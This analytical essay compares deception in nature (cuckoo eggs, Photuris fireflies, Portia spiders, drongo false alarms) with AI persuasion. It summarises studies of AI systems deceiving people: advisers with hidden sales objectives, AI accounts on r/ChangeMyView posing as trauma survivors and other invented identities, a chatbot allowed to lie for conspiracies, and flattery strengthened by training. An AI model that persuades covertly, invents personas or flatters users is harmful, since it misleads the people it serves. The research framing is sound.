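# Coevolution of deception and detection in nature as an analogy for AI persuasion

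## Background: deceivers and detectors in nature, and AI that persuades

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which then raise its young. Biologists call an animal that does this a brood parasite, and the bird it exploits a host. One regular host in Europe is the reed warbler, a small songbird that lives in reed beds. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, describe experiments at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire in which researchers put painted resin eggs into reed warbler nests. In 1985 and 1986, the birds rejected 31 of the 42 eggs that looked unlike their own, but only 1 of the 25 that looked like their own. But when reed warblers accept a real cuckoo egg and it hatches, they usually feed the chick, even though it has pushed everything else out of the nest and soon outgrows them.

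AI systems now talk with people, advise them and sometimes try to change their minds, and both halves of this record turn up in arguments about them. If a small bird can pick a forged egg out of its clutch, perhaps people can learn to spot deceptive arguments. But the same kind of bird will also wear itself out feeding an impostor, so there may be deceptions that people will go on falling for. Biologists have spent decades working out why animals resist deception in some cases and fail in others, so their research is a reasonable place to look for guidance, provided the cases are alike.

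### Signals, deceivers, targets and models

A signal is an act or feature of one party that changes what another party does, such as birdsong or the colour of an egg. Biologists usually define it more narrowly. Billings and Blumstein (2019), in an encyclopedia entry on animal communication, favour Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, which requires that a signal evolved because of its effect on others and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A chatbot's sentence would not meet that definition, so a comparison with AI needs the broader one.

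The deceiver is the party that gains by getting another to respond as if something false were true. The target is the party whose response the deceiver exploits: a host bird, a predator, a prey animal or a person. Where the deceiver works by resemblance there is also a model, the honest original that it resembles. The reed warbler's own egg is the model for the cuckoo's forgery. (Computing has its own use of the word, so software is always an "AI model" or "AI system" below.)

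### Deception without intention

Biologists use a functional definition of deception, which is based on effects rather than intent. In everyday speech, deceiving someone requires intent, but a definition that required it would exclude most deception in nature, where an egg can mislead without meaning to. It would also require us to settle what chatbots intend before we could claim that they deceive anyone.

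*The Evolution of Animal Communication* (Searcy and Nowicki, 2005) defines deception by three conditions: a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. The book's example is an alarm call. Animals usually give the call when a predator is near, so fleeing is the appropriate response. An animal that calls when there is no predator has deceived the others if it gains from their fleeing, but has merely made an error if it gains nothing.

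The same functional definition applies to both orchids and chatbots. Some *Ophrys* orchids resemble female bees. A male tries to mate with the flower, which would make sense if it were a female bee, and carries off its pollen. A chatbot that falsely tells a customer an offer ends tonight also meets the definition if the customer buys and the shop profits. The definition is useful because it applies regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the chatbot, but for the same reason it doesn't help assign blame.

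*Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023), a philosophy paper, tries to tighten the definition by dropping the reference to benefit, partly because people sometimes deceive out of kindness or spite. On its account, a trait is deceptive when its function is to partly copy something else, called the model, and so produce in the receiver the state the model would have produced, but with false content. This function can come from natural selection, as the orchid's does, or from human intentions. Ordinary lies therefore have a model too, which is what an honest speaker would say.

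*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) borrows directly from the study of animal signals. It counts a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief and reasonably acts on it, the action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, and the belief differs from the signaller's own. The first conditions are close to Searcy and Nowicki's, but the last depends on the signaller's mental state, and an orchid has no beliefs. Searcy and Nowicki's older condition, that what the signal normally means is not the case, is safer for a comparison across species and machines.

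A second difference is whether withholding information counts as deception. Chen and colleagues include strategic omissions, but Searcy and Nowicki doubt that withholding a signal should usually count as deceit, and Artiga and Paternotte distinguish hiding the truth from deceiving. An AI system that misleads by leaving things out is therefore a borderline case in the biology.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish deception from what engineers call hallucination, in which a system produces false material because it lacks knowledge or skill. An invented citation is an error if it appears haphazardly, but it starts to look like deception if the falsehood recurs reliably, becomes more likely when it brings a benefit, and demonstrably influences the receiver. Deceptive alarm calls differ from mistaken ones in much the same way.

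### The cuckoo's breeding cycle

About 1 per cent of bird species depend entirely on other species to raise their young, and the habit has evolved seven separate times, according to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014) in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites and Their Hosts*. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* (2024) reports that the common cuckoo alone has used the nests of 276 host species. Feeney and colleagues follow the contest between parasite and host through the host's nesting cycle, where the parasite's methods of deception and the host's defences both change at each stage.

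The first stage comes before the cuckoo lays her egg. She watches nests from a hidden or distant perch. Hosts that recognise her may mob her, calling and attacking, which can drive her off. Her plumage resembles a hawk's, which makes small birds less willing to come close. But some hosts can tell a cuckoo from a sparrowhawk, and others learn to mob from their neighbours. Cuckoos in turn come in more than one colour form, and hosts may mob the rarer form less.

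The female cuckoo's call also seems to help her. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played recordings to two populations of Oriental reed warblers. The female's call, which may mimic a sparrowhawk's, made the birds leave their nests more often than the calls of male cuckoos or doves did. *Why cuckoos remove host eggs* (2023) reports that parasites usually lay an egg in 3 to 10 seconds, while other birds take 20 to 103 minutes. The cuckoo sometimes removes one or two host eggs on the same visit.

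At the egg stage, hosts seem to detect foreign eggs both by comparing eggs with an internal template of their own eggs and by looking for the odd one out. A host that finds a foreign egg may throw it out, bury it in the nest lining, build a new nest on top, or desert the nest. In response, cuckoos have evolved eggs that mimic the host's, and some cuckoo species have split into races whose eggs match those of a favoured host.

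How often a cuckoo's egg is rejected depends heavily on the host species. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* (2014) reports that where reed warblers and great reed warblers nest side by side, reed warblers rejected 61.8 per cent of eggs painted plain brown or blue, and great reed warblers rejected 92.9 per cent. For eggs from other nests of the host's own species, the rates were 3.6 and 13.6 per cent.

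If the egg survives, the cuckoo chick hatches and pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest, which leaves it with all the food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) cites evidence that one cuckoo chick's begging calls stimulate reed warbler parents as much as a whole brood of their own would. Many hosts never reject the chick.

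Some hosts do detect cuckoo chicks, though biologists were slow to discover this. Feeney and colleagues describe superb fairy-wrens in Australia that abandon a nest when it holds a single chick, and gerygones, small Australasian songbirds, that drag out a newly hatched cuckoo within hours. Even reed warblers sometimes abandon a chick that takes unusually long to fledge. So "hosts cannot detect chicks" is a fair description of many hosts, but too strong as a general statement.

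The last stage begins when the young parasite leaves the nest but still needs feeding. There is little evidence about this stage. Feeney and colleagues report only one experimental case, from South America. Fledglings of the screaming cowbird, another brood parasite, look and sound like those of their main host, the baywing, and survive better than the fledglings of a less similar parasite.

### Mimicry

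Brood parasites often use mimicry, but mimicry is a much larger family. Artiga and Paternotte distinguish its types by what the mimic gets out of the resemblance:

| Type | Deceiver | Model | Target | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batesian | Harmless snake with coloured rings | Venomous coral snake | Predator | Leaves it alone |
| Aggressive | Female *Photuris* firefly | Flash pattern of a female *Photinus* firefly | Male *Photinus* firefly | Comes to mate and gets eaten |
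| Reproductive | Flower with no reward | Flower with a reward | Pollinator | Visits and spreads pollen |

A fourth type, Müllerian mimicry, is usually not deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a predator that has tried one is right to avoid both.

The success of Batesian mimicry usually depends on how common the mimics are, an effect called frequency dependence. If harmless ringed snakes became very common, the rings would stop being a good guide to danger. Müllerian mimics, by contrast, benefit from being common, because each additional bad-tasting butterfly with the same pattern helps teach predators to avoid it.

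A copy only has to be good enough to fool its target, given the target's senses and the time it has to look. The spider-tailed viper's tail lures birds, though it would not pass for a spider on close inspection. Human observers can also miss features of a copy, as they did with the red-chested cuckoo's egg mimicry until measurements of reflected light revealed them. An expert's opinion of how good a copy looks is therefore weak evidence of how well it deceives its targets.

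### Signals between predator and prey

Predators and prey also signal to each other, sometimes with bad results for the prey, as with the fireflies in the table. But a conflict of interest does not by itself make a signal worthless to its target. *A primer on animal communication* (2013) gives the example of rattlesnakes and ground squirrels. Warm snakes are more dangerous to the squirrels than cold ones, and their rattles are louder and click faster. The squirrels respond differently to the two sounds.

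### Arms races

Coevolution means that two or more species undergo heritable change in response to each other. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs described the form that most people now have in mind. An adaptation on one side changes the selection pressure on the other, which produces a counter-adaptation. If this happens in both directions, the result can be runaway escalation, even if neither side understands what is happening. As a rough example, cuckoo hosts that throw out odd eggs leave more young, so rejection spreads. Cuckoos whose eggs look less odd then leave more young, so mimicry spreads. The cuckoo eggs are now harder to recognise, and hosts that are better at spotting them have the advantage.

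Dawkins and Krebs classified arms races by whether they run between species or within one, and by whether they are symmetric, as when rival males compete in the same way, or asymmetric, as when one side attacks and the other defends. Their example of an asymmetric race between species is the race between cuckoos and their hosts.

They also suggested that stronger selection can give one side an advantage, which they called the life-dinner principle. Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* entry quotes the fable behind the name, in which the rabbit outruns the fox because it runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. With brood parasites, the defender may have less at stake. A cuckoo that fools no host leaves no young. At Wicken Fen in 1985, cuckoos parasitised 24 per cent of reed warbler nests, a heavy toll, but most nests escaped.

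Dawkins and Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race, though the term suggests that things only get worse. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its optimum and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point that suits them, as flowers and bees perhaps have, or the contest may cycle. They did not claim that most evolution works through arms races.

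A change in behaviour can also look like evolution. By 2012 cuckoos at Wicken Fen had become so scarce that they parasitised about 1 per cent of nests, and the warblers rejected only 11 of 59 unfamiliar-looking eggs. Thorogood and Davies attribute this low rejection rate largely to flexible behaviour, with birds adjusting their defences to the local risk. People also adjust within a lifetime, so this part of the analogy may hold better than the parts that depend on genes.

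### Manipulation and resistance

Dawkins and Krebs had already attacked the idea that animals signal to share information. In a later chapter in *Animal signals*, Krebs and Dawkins (1984) suggested that manipulation might often begin with what they called mind-reading, in which one animal uses tell-tale signs to predict what another will do. A dog sees bared teeth, expects an attack and runs. The other dog can then benefit from baring its teeth even when it lacks the strength or will to fight. The target's sensitivity gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Selection should then act to "increase the power of manipulators and to increase resistance to it" (quoted in Noble, 1999, *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*). Where both parties want the same outcome, Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to become quiet and take little effort,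 like "conspiratorial whispers".

Searcy and Nowicki object that if signals were mostly manipulation, targets would do better to ignore them, and sending them would then be pointless. Noble tested the argument with simple mathematical games and computer simulations. Signalling evolved in these models only when it served both parties, and high-effort arms races between pushy signallers and sceptical receivers did not develop. But signals did take less effort as the parties' interests converged, which supports part of the original argument.

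The cuckoo chick gets fed because it exploits a response that the warbler needs for raising its own chicks, which also beg. This kind of deception depends on signals being honest on average, meaning honest often enough that the receiver does better by responding than by ignoring them. Searcy and Nowicki point out that deceptive signals need not even be rare, as long as responding to an honest one is valuable enough and a mistake does little harm. Something similar could hold for people and AI systems. Someone who gets useful answers from a chatbot every day has a good reason to keep listening, and could therefore also be swayed by the occasional answer that serves somebody else.

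### AI persuaders and the people they address

An AI persuader is an AI system that tries to change what a person believes or does, either for itself or for an operator such as a shop, a political party or a government. "Trying" again has a functional meaning here, which is that training or instructions have shaped the system's output towards that result. Researchers have measured in experiments how much such systems can change people's opinions.

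Plenty of persuasion is honest. An AI system that persuades a smoker to quit by giving accurate figures deceives nobody. A system deceives when it achieves its aim by getting a person to respond as if something false were true. Chen and colleagues list several ways a system can do this, including bluffing about how much it knows, flattering users by agreeing with their mistaken views to win approval, and hiding a falsehood in fluent technical detail. A person who rejects all AI persuasion to avoid being deceived would also reject accurate information. Reed warblers run a similar risk when they eject foreign eggs from their nests. In 8 of the 17 ejections that Thorogood and Davies count for 1985 and 1986, the warblers also lost at least one of their own eggs or had one damaged.

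A cuckoo gains offspring by deceiving its hosts. With an AI system, it is less clear whose gain counts. The gain might be a higher score in training, continued use, or sales for the operator, and these can conflict. The deceiver in a given case may be the AI system, the operator, or both together.

Another difference is that people have others defending them, whereas a reed warbler learns a little from its neighbours but mostly guards its own nest. Platforms can label or remove accounts, developers can train and test their systems, and governments can set rules and punish fraud. Other AI systems can check claims or watch for manipulation, but this makes them possible targets too. Under the definition that Chen and colleagues use, the deceived party may be a person, an automated evaluation or another AI system. A finding about a lone host therefore applies more directly to a lone user than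 to a society with several layers of defence.

### Two opposed inferences

One hopeful inference is that people will keep up with AI persuaders because detectors in nature keep up with deceivers. Evidence supports the premise about nature. Oriental reed warblers in China reject nearly every egg that looks unlike their own, and some that closely mimic them, according to *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* (2024).

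The opposite inference is that people may be fooled indefinitely, as some hosts are. Many hosts keep feeding the cuckoo chick, which supports this inference.

Each inference starts from something true about birds, and in the reed warbler's case the facts are about the same bird, but the target is in a different position in each. At the egg stage, the warbler can compare the cuckoo's egg with its own. By the time the cuckoo chick is begging, there is usually nothing left in the nest to compare it with. Anyone who cites the cuckoo in an argument about AI has to say which of these positions a person facing an AI persuader is in.

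## Finding the biological case that matches

The reed warbler may be a poor match for a person facing an AI persuader. A cuckoo lays one egg in a nest and leaves, so it can't try a different egg if the warbler hesitates, whereas a chatbot gets a reply after nearly every message and can change its approach in the next one. A few other animals also adjust their deception to the target's response, and their targets detect it or miss it for largely different reasons than the warbler does. Anyone using biology to forecast AI persuasion therefore has to choose an animal first, and four questions help with the choice.

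### Who gains?

In most animals, the one that sends the deceptive signal also gets the food or the offspring. Human hunters are an exception. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, searched an archive of ethnographic texts and found 357 examples of people deceiving prey, from 145 cultures. The Eastern Toraja of Southeast Asia, for instance, used a tame buffalo cow on a line to attract buffalo for the hunter to catch.

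An AI system that works for an operator is in much the same position as the cow. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with help from an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an option that was worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times. One type of worse option was a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. If a real shop ran an adviser like that, the shop would be the deceiver because it would collect the money.

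The AI system can also be the one that gains, in a functional sense. If developers train a system on users' ratings, and users rate flattering answers higher, training will strengthen the flattery even if no operator wants it. The flattery persists because it scored well, much as a cuckoo's egg pattern persists because eggs with that pattern hatched.

A third possibility is that the idea itself benefits, by being spread. A chain letter spreads because it gets people to copy it, whether or not that benefits its author, and a text that passes between people and AI systems could spread in the same way.

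The matching biological case shows what would have to change for the deception to stop. Fines can make deception unprofitable for a shop, but they won't do much about flattery that a developer never intended. Stopping that flattery requires changing what training rewards.

### Is an honest model being copied?

If the deception has a model, meaning an original that it copies, it should be possible to name it. A phishing email, for instance, copies a message from a bank. When there is a model, frequency dependence is relevant and a target that can compare the copy and the original side by side has an advantage, but neither point applies without one.

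Almost anything can be given a model if the model is described loosely enough. For ordinary lies, Artiga and Paternotte's model is the honest speaker. That may be right as philosophy, but it gives a target nothing to compare the lie with. The useful models for a forecast are those a target could inspect, such as a real bank's website or a real doctor's registration.

### Does the target ever benefit from responding?

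Targets usually benefit from the honest version of a signal, but only some also benefit from the deceiver itself. A male firefly gains from answering females of his own species, but he never gains from answering the predatory *Photuris* female that imitates them. If he could recognise her, he should always avoid her. The choice is harder for a target that gets something useful from the deceiver most of the time, because avoiding it altogether would mean losing that benefit.

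Many people who use chatbots are in the harder position. Sabour and colleagues' participants mostly thought well even of the advisers that were working against them. In the financial scenarios, according to Nonalgorithmic, 97.5 per cent called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8 per cent for the adviser with only a hidden objective and 78.9 per cent for the one that also had a set of influence tactics. People who called the last two helpful may have got some real help along with the bad advice, or they may not have noticed that the advice was bad. Either way, they had little reason to stop asking for it.

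### Does the deceiver adjust during an encounter?

Deceivers can adapt on several timescales. A cuckoo lineage changes over generations, and an AI system changes when developers retrain it. A deceiver may also choose a tactic to suit its target before it begins, or switch tactics partway through because the last one failed. An AI system can in principle do all of these, so it helps to ask which a given system actually does.

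There is some evidence that interaction makes AI persuasion stronger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o shifted British participants' political opinions 41 per cent more than a fixed message written by AI did, and the advantage was 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. But a conversation also gives a system more room to make its case, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the system adjusting to people's replies.

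### Cuckoos, fireflies and spiders

The cuckoo's egg is the right comparison for a deceiver that commits to a forgery in advance. Each female lays the type of egg she inherited, and the host accepts or rejects it. A mass mailing of the same fake invoice works roughly like this, and the senders improve the invoice between campaigns.

*Photuris* fireflies are a little more flexible. When a male of another species flashes in flight, a *Photuris* female answers as a female of his species would, and she can do this for more than one species. But she chooses from replies she already has, and the exchange ends when the male approaches, whether or not she catches him.

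*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that eat other spiders, some of them larger and more venomous than themselves. A spider in its web detects prey, mates and rivals largely through vibrations. Moser and colleagues describe how *Portia* exploits this by making false vibrations on the web. It tries different patterns until one gets a useful reaction, then keeps using that one, so the target's own behaviour guides the search. *Portia* can therefore deceive a spider for which it has no ready-made signal.

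Such flexibility seems to be rare. Moser and colleagues note that purely behavioural aggressive mimicry, with no lure or disguise built into the body, is consistently documented in just a few species. Most of what biologists know about deception comes from deceivers that can't change their approach during an encounter.

### The fork-tailed drongo

The fork-tailed drongo is an African bird that steals food by raising false alarms. In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. The birds were used to people and wore coloured leg rings so that observers could tell them apart.

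These drongos spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, including meerkats and a group-living bird called the pied babbler. When a drongo sees a predator, it gives a true alarm call and the other animals run for cover. They benefit from its presence because they can spend less time on watch and find more food. But when one of them finds a large food item, the drongo may give a false alarm, then take the food the animal leaves behind. Stolen food makes up 23 per cent by weight of what drongos eat.

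Each drongo has 9 to 32 alarm calls. Across the population, researchers have recorded 51 types of call in false alarms. Six are the drongo's own, and 45 are copies of other species' alarms. Flower and colleagues watched 688 attempted thefts over 847.5 hours. Drongos that could copy a target's alarm used it more often when stealing from that target than from others.

Two playback experiments tested what the drongos gain from these calls. In one, the researchers gave 20 babblers a food item each and played them four drongo sounds at 20-minute intervals: a non-alarm call, the drongo's own alarm, a copied starling alarm and a copied babbler alarm. They timed how long each babbler took to go back to feeding. Both copied alarms kept the babblers away from their food for longer than the drongo's own alarm did. The copied babbler alarm worked no better than the copied starling alarm, so matching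 the target's own call gave no added benefit here.

The other experiment tested repetition. Each of 22 babblers heard sets of three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. In half the sets, all three calls were the same type, and the babblers' response had shrunk by the third. In the other half, the third call was a different type, and the response stayed as strong as before. The result was the same whether the call changed from the drongo's own alarm to the starling's or the other way round.

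Wild drongos do change their calls. Researchers saw 42 drongos make a total of 151 repeat attempts on targets they had already tried, and the birds switched to a new type of call 74 per cent of the time on average. They were more likely to switch after a failed attempt, and when they did, they got the food more often than drongos that kept the same call.

The evidence for the value of varying calls is stronger than the evidence for the value of responding to feedback, which is what makes the drongo resemble a chatbot. The playback results on repetition are clear (p < 0.004 for the decline and p < 0.002 for the difference in response to the third call). The two field results, which suggest that drongos respond to failure and profit from doing so, are only just significant, at p = 0.039 and p = 0.045. Even without feedback, a drongo that switched calls at random most of the time would avoid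 much of the babblers' growing indifference.

Flower and colleagues also point out that the trick may not work forever. Targets might eventually ignore all of a drongo's calls. A species that could recognise individual drongos might learn which ones to distrust, whatever call they used.

### The closest match for a persuader that learns from replies

Of the four, the drongo is the closest match for an AI persuader that talks to the same person repeatedly and is useful to that person most of the time. In both cases, the same sender gives honest and false signals, the target gains overall from listening, and the deceiver changes tactics when one stops working. *Portia* also changes tactics, perhaps in a purer form, but its targets gain nothing from it, so it better matches a scam chatbot that contacts strangers and tries one story after another until somebody pays.

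| Case | Who gains | What it copies | Does the target benefit from this deceiver? | Does it adjust to the target's response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuckoo's egg | The cuckoo | The host's egg | No | No |
| *Photuris* firefly | The firefly | Another species' mating flash | No | It picks a reply to suit the male |
| *Portia* spider | The spider | Vibrations that matter to the resident spider | No | Yes, until something works |
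| Fork-tailed drongo | The drongo | True alarms, its own and other species' | Yes, from true alarms | Yes, between attempts |
| Assistant with a hidden sales objective | The operator | An impartial adviser | Usually | It can |
| Chatbot that openly argues a case | Whoever set its goal | Nothing a user could inspect | Often | It can |

The drongo is still an imperfect match in two ways. All its false alarms carry the same message, that there is danger and the listener should run, whereas a chatbot can change the message itself, from a price to an emotional story to a statistic. A babbler also has to decide at once, because ignoring a true alarm could kill it, while somebody reading an argument about tax policy can close the window and ask a friend.

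The drongo fits the analogy, but it has been studied less than the cuckoo. Research on cuckoos covers hundreds of host species and decades of experiments, whereas the central results on drongos come from one population in one desert. It would be a mistake to choose the drongo for its fit and then fill gaps in the evidence with findings about cuckoos.

### The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView

The best-documented case of AI posing as human to persuade people is an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes their mind can award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments there without disclosing that AI had written them.

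Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts that the moderators later released. They report that the software generated sixteen candidate replies for each post, an AI judge ranked them in a tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay. Some replies came from general-purpose AI systems, and some of these drew on other AI systems' guesses, based on the poster's history, about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on past comments that had earned deltas.

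This only weakly resembles a drongo with sixteen calls. The tournament took place before the poster saw anything, so the AI judge's preferences decided the winner, not the target's response. The archive holds 1,532 comments on 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never made a second attempt in the same thread. They adapted to the forum through training and to the individual through profiling, but there is hardly any sign that they adapted to the individual's replies.

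Some of the accounts' behaviour was plainly mimicry. Every comment passed for the work of a human forum member. In 657 comments, or 42.9 per cent, the account also claimed a personal identity to support its argument. The identities listed in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The models being mimicked are real people with those histories, whom readers have good reason to listen to. These claims meet Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception if they made readers give the argument more weight.

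The 42.9 per cent figure counts comments with any first-person claim about profession, background or experience, not just those that posed as trauma survivors. An AI system labelled the comments, but the researchers checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. The analysis covers only what the comments contained, so it doesn't show whether those with invented identities changed more minds.

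Other features of the comments were not mimicry. About three-quarters cited outside sources, and 93.3 per cent disagreed with or corrected the poster. Readers check a citation's accuracy against its source, not against a more authentic commenter. Guessing a poster's politics from old posts is closer to what Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading.

The AI accounts did not imitate human commenters especially well. Nearly all of their comments made some claim to authority, while most human counter-arguments on the forum made none, according to earlier studies that Jaidka and Ahmed use as a baseline. The baseline comes from other threads, so the comparison is rough. Still, the moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them after it had ended. Someone reading a single comment may not notice a difference that is clear across 1,500.

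On the functional definition, the research team was the deceiver and the AI systems were its decoy. The AI systems wrote the false identities but had nothing to gain from them. The researchers set the goal, stood to gain the data, and told at least some of the systems to disregard ethical implications. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, team members reviewed the comments before they went up. The consequences also fell on the team. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning.

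The case is good evidence of what covert AI persuaders do, but it is hard to say how well the deception worked. Public reports give totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account, but these mean little unless we know how many a human commenter would have earned on the same posts. The university told reporters that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

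### Chatbots that do not pretend to be anyone

Much of the research on AI persuasion involves no disguise. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers and championship debaters in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, mainly because they could supply more information faster. That advantage doesn't depend on resembling an honest original, so mimicry describes it poorly.

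Posing as a human may not make an AI more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so the result may not hold for politics. But it fits with other evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does little to make it less persuasive.

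A chatbot can deceive people without disguising what it is. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI system. The system never posed as anything else, but the researchers told it to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It shifted people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling it to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that much of its success in promoting them depended on false claims.

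The cuckoo's egg is almost useless as an analogy for a case like this. A user can't look for the odd one out, because the conversation has only one source and it is openly an AI system. The drongo's alarm call is a better analogy, because babblers know the call comes from somewhere nearby but can't tell from the sound whether a hawk is coming. They would have to look for the hawk, just as a user would have to check the AI's claim.

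### Eight weeks of covert argument

A persuader also needs opportunities. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

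Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The experiment's covert and open chatbots held different kinds of conversation, so its results don't show that hidden persuasion fails. The covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject, while the open one began with it. A person who spent eight weeks asking about recipes and spreadsheets would have met very little covert argument. The advisers in Sabour and colleagues' study also hid their aims, and they shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. But their users had come for advice on the very decision the adviser was meant to influence, and were choosing between products or ways of coping rather than defending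 a political opinion.

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This seems right for an assistant that waits for questions. It also offers one explanation for the contrast that *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws between strong results in studies and a lack of evidence that AI is changing minds outside them. But the argument is weaker for accounts that enter debates other people have started, such as those on r/ChangeMyView, where everybody who posts has asked for the other side's case.

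Natural deceivers face the same constraint. A drongo has to wait until a babbler finds something worth stealing, and a cuckoo has to find a nest at the right stage. Comparing deceivers only by how targets respond to their signals overestimates those that rarely get the chance to send one.

### How the choice of animal changes the forecast

Each animal comparison suggests a different answer to whether people who use an AI assistant every day for a year will become harder to mislead.

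The cuckoo's egg suggests that people will get better at detecting deception where they can compare a forgery with the real thing, and that the forgeries will then improve too. The fireflies suggest that people may not improve much, because a male that ignored every doubtful flash would also miss real mates. *Portia* suggests that experience won't help at all, since a spider that falls for the trick doesn't live to learn from it. The drongo suggests that people will start to discount tactics they have met several times but remain open to new ones.

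These forecasts are about the same people and the same software, so a writer can get the forecast they want by choosing the animal. One sign of this is that the writer justifies the choice only by its outcome, rather than by features of the deceiver and the target. A writer who says "People will adapt, just as hosts learned to reject cuckoo eggs" has given the outcome but no reason to think that people are in a similar position to hosts at the egg stage.

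Another check is to look for a case that fits equally well but came out differently. Great reed warblers reject far more painted eggs than reed warblers nesting beside them, though the same species of cuckoo threatens both. A writer who bases a forecast on one of these birds should be able to explain why people resemble it more than the other.

Writers can also quote selectively from a single experiment. They could reassure readers by reporting that babblers lose interest in a repeated false alarm, or frighten them by reporting that the same 22 birds respond at full strength when the alarm changes. With the AI evidence, a writer could likewise quote only the 1-point or only the 21-point figure from Velez and colleagues' experiment.

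The best protection is to write down answers to the four questions about the AI system before looking up how any animal's targets fared. If the answers match the drongo, the forecast has to include the results from both halves of the babbler experiment, even if one is unwelcome.

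## Weighing missed deceptions against false alarms

A pied babbler can't tell a drongo's false alarms from its true ones by their sound, so it risks losing its food if it responds and being killed if it doesn't. Most targets of deception have a slightly easier task, since deceptive signals usually differ somewhat from honest ones. But they still have to weigh the benefits of suspicion against its drawbacks, and signal detection theory is the standard way to do that.

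### Overlapping signals

Suppose a host bird scores each egg in its nest by how different it looks from the bird's own typical egg. The host's eggs vary, so they don't all score zero. Cuckoo eggs vary too, and the best mimics score quite low. A graph of how often each score occurs would have two overlapping humps, one for the host's eggs and one for cuckoo eggs, and an egg with a score in the overlap could belong to either bird.

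Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, review how biologists have applied this picture to egg rejection. The host has a threshold, a score above which it rejects an egg, and there are four possible results:

| | Target rejects the signal | Target accepts the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signal is deceptive | Hit | Miss |
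| Signal is honest | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, h, is the share of deceptive signals the target rejects. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of honest signals it rejects.

Discrimination depends on how far apart the two humps are relative to their width. If both humps are normal curves of the same width, the usual measure is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A host with h = 0.6 and f = 0.2 has a d′ of about 1.1. Suppose it lowers its threshold and starts rejecting eggs that look less suspicious. Its hit rate might rise to 0.8, but its false-alarm rate would rise to 0.4 and d′ would still be about 1.1. The bird would catch more cuckoo eggs but be no better at telling them from its own. To reach h = 0.8 while keeping f at 0.2, it would need a d′ of about 1.7.

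A hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the target's judgment, because a bird that threw out every egg, including its own, would have a perfect hit rate.

Some hosts respond to the direction in which an egg's colour differs from their own, not just to how much it differs. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe thrushes in Europe and North America that reject eggs browner than their own but are more tolerant of eggs that differ towards blue-green. A parasite's egg that is too blue-green is therefore more likely to be accepted than one that differs equally towards brown.

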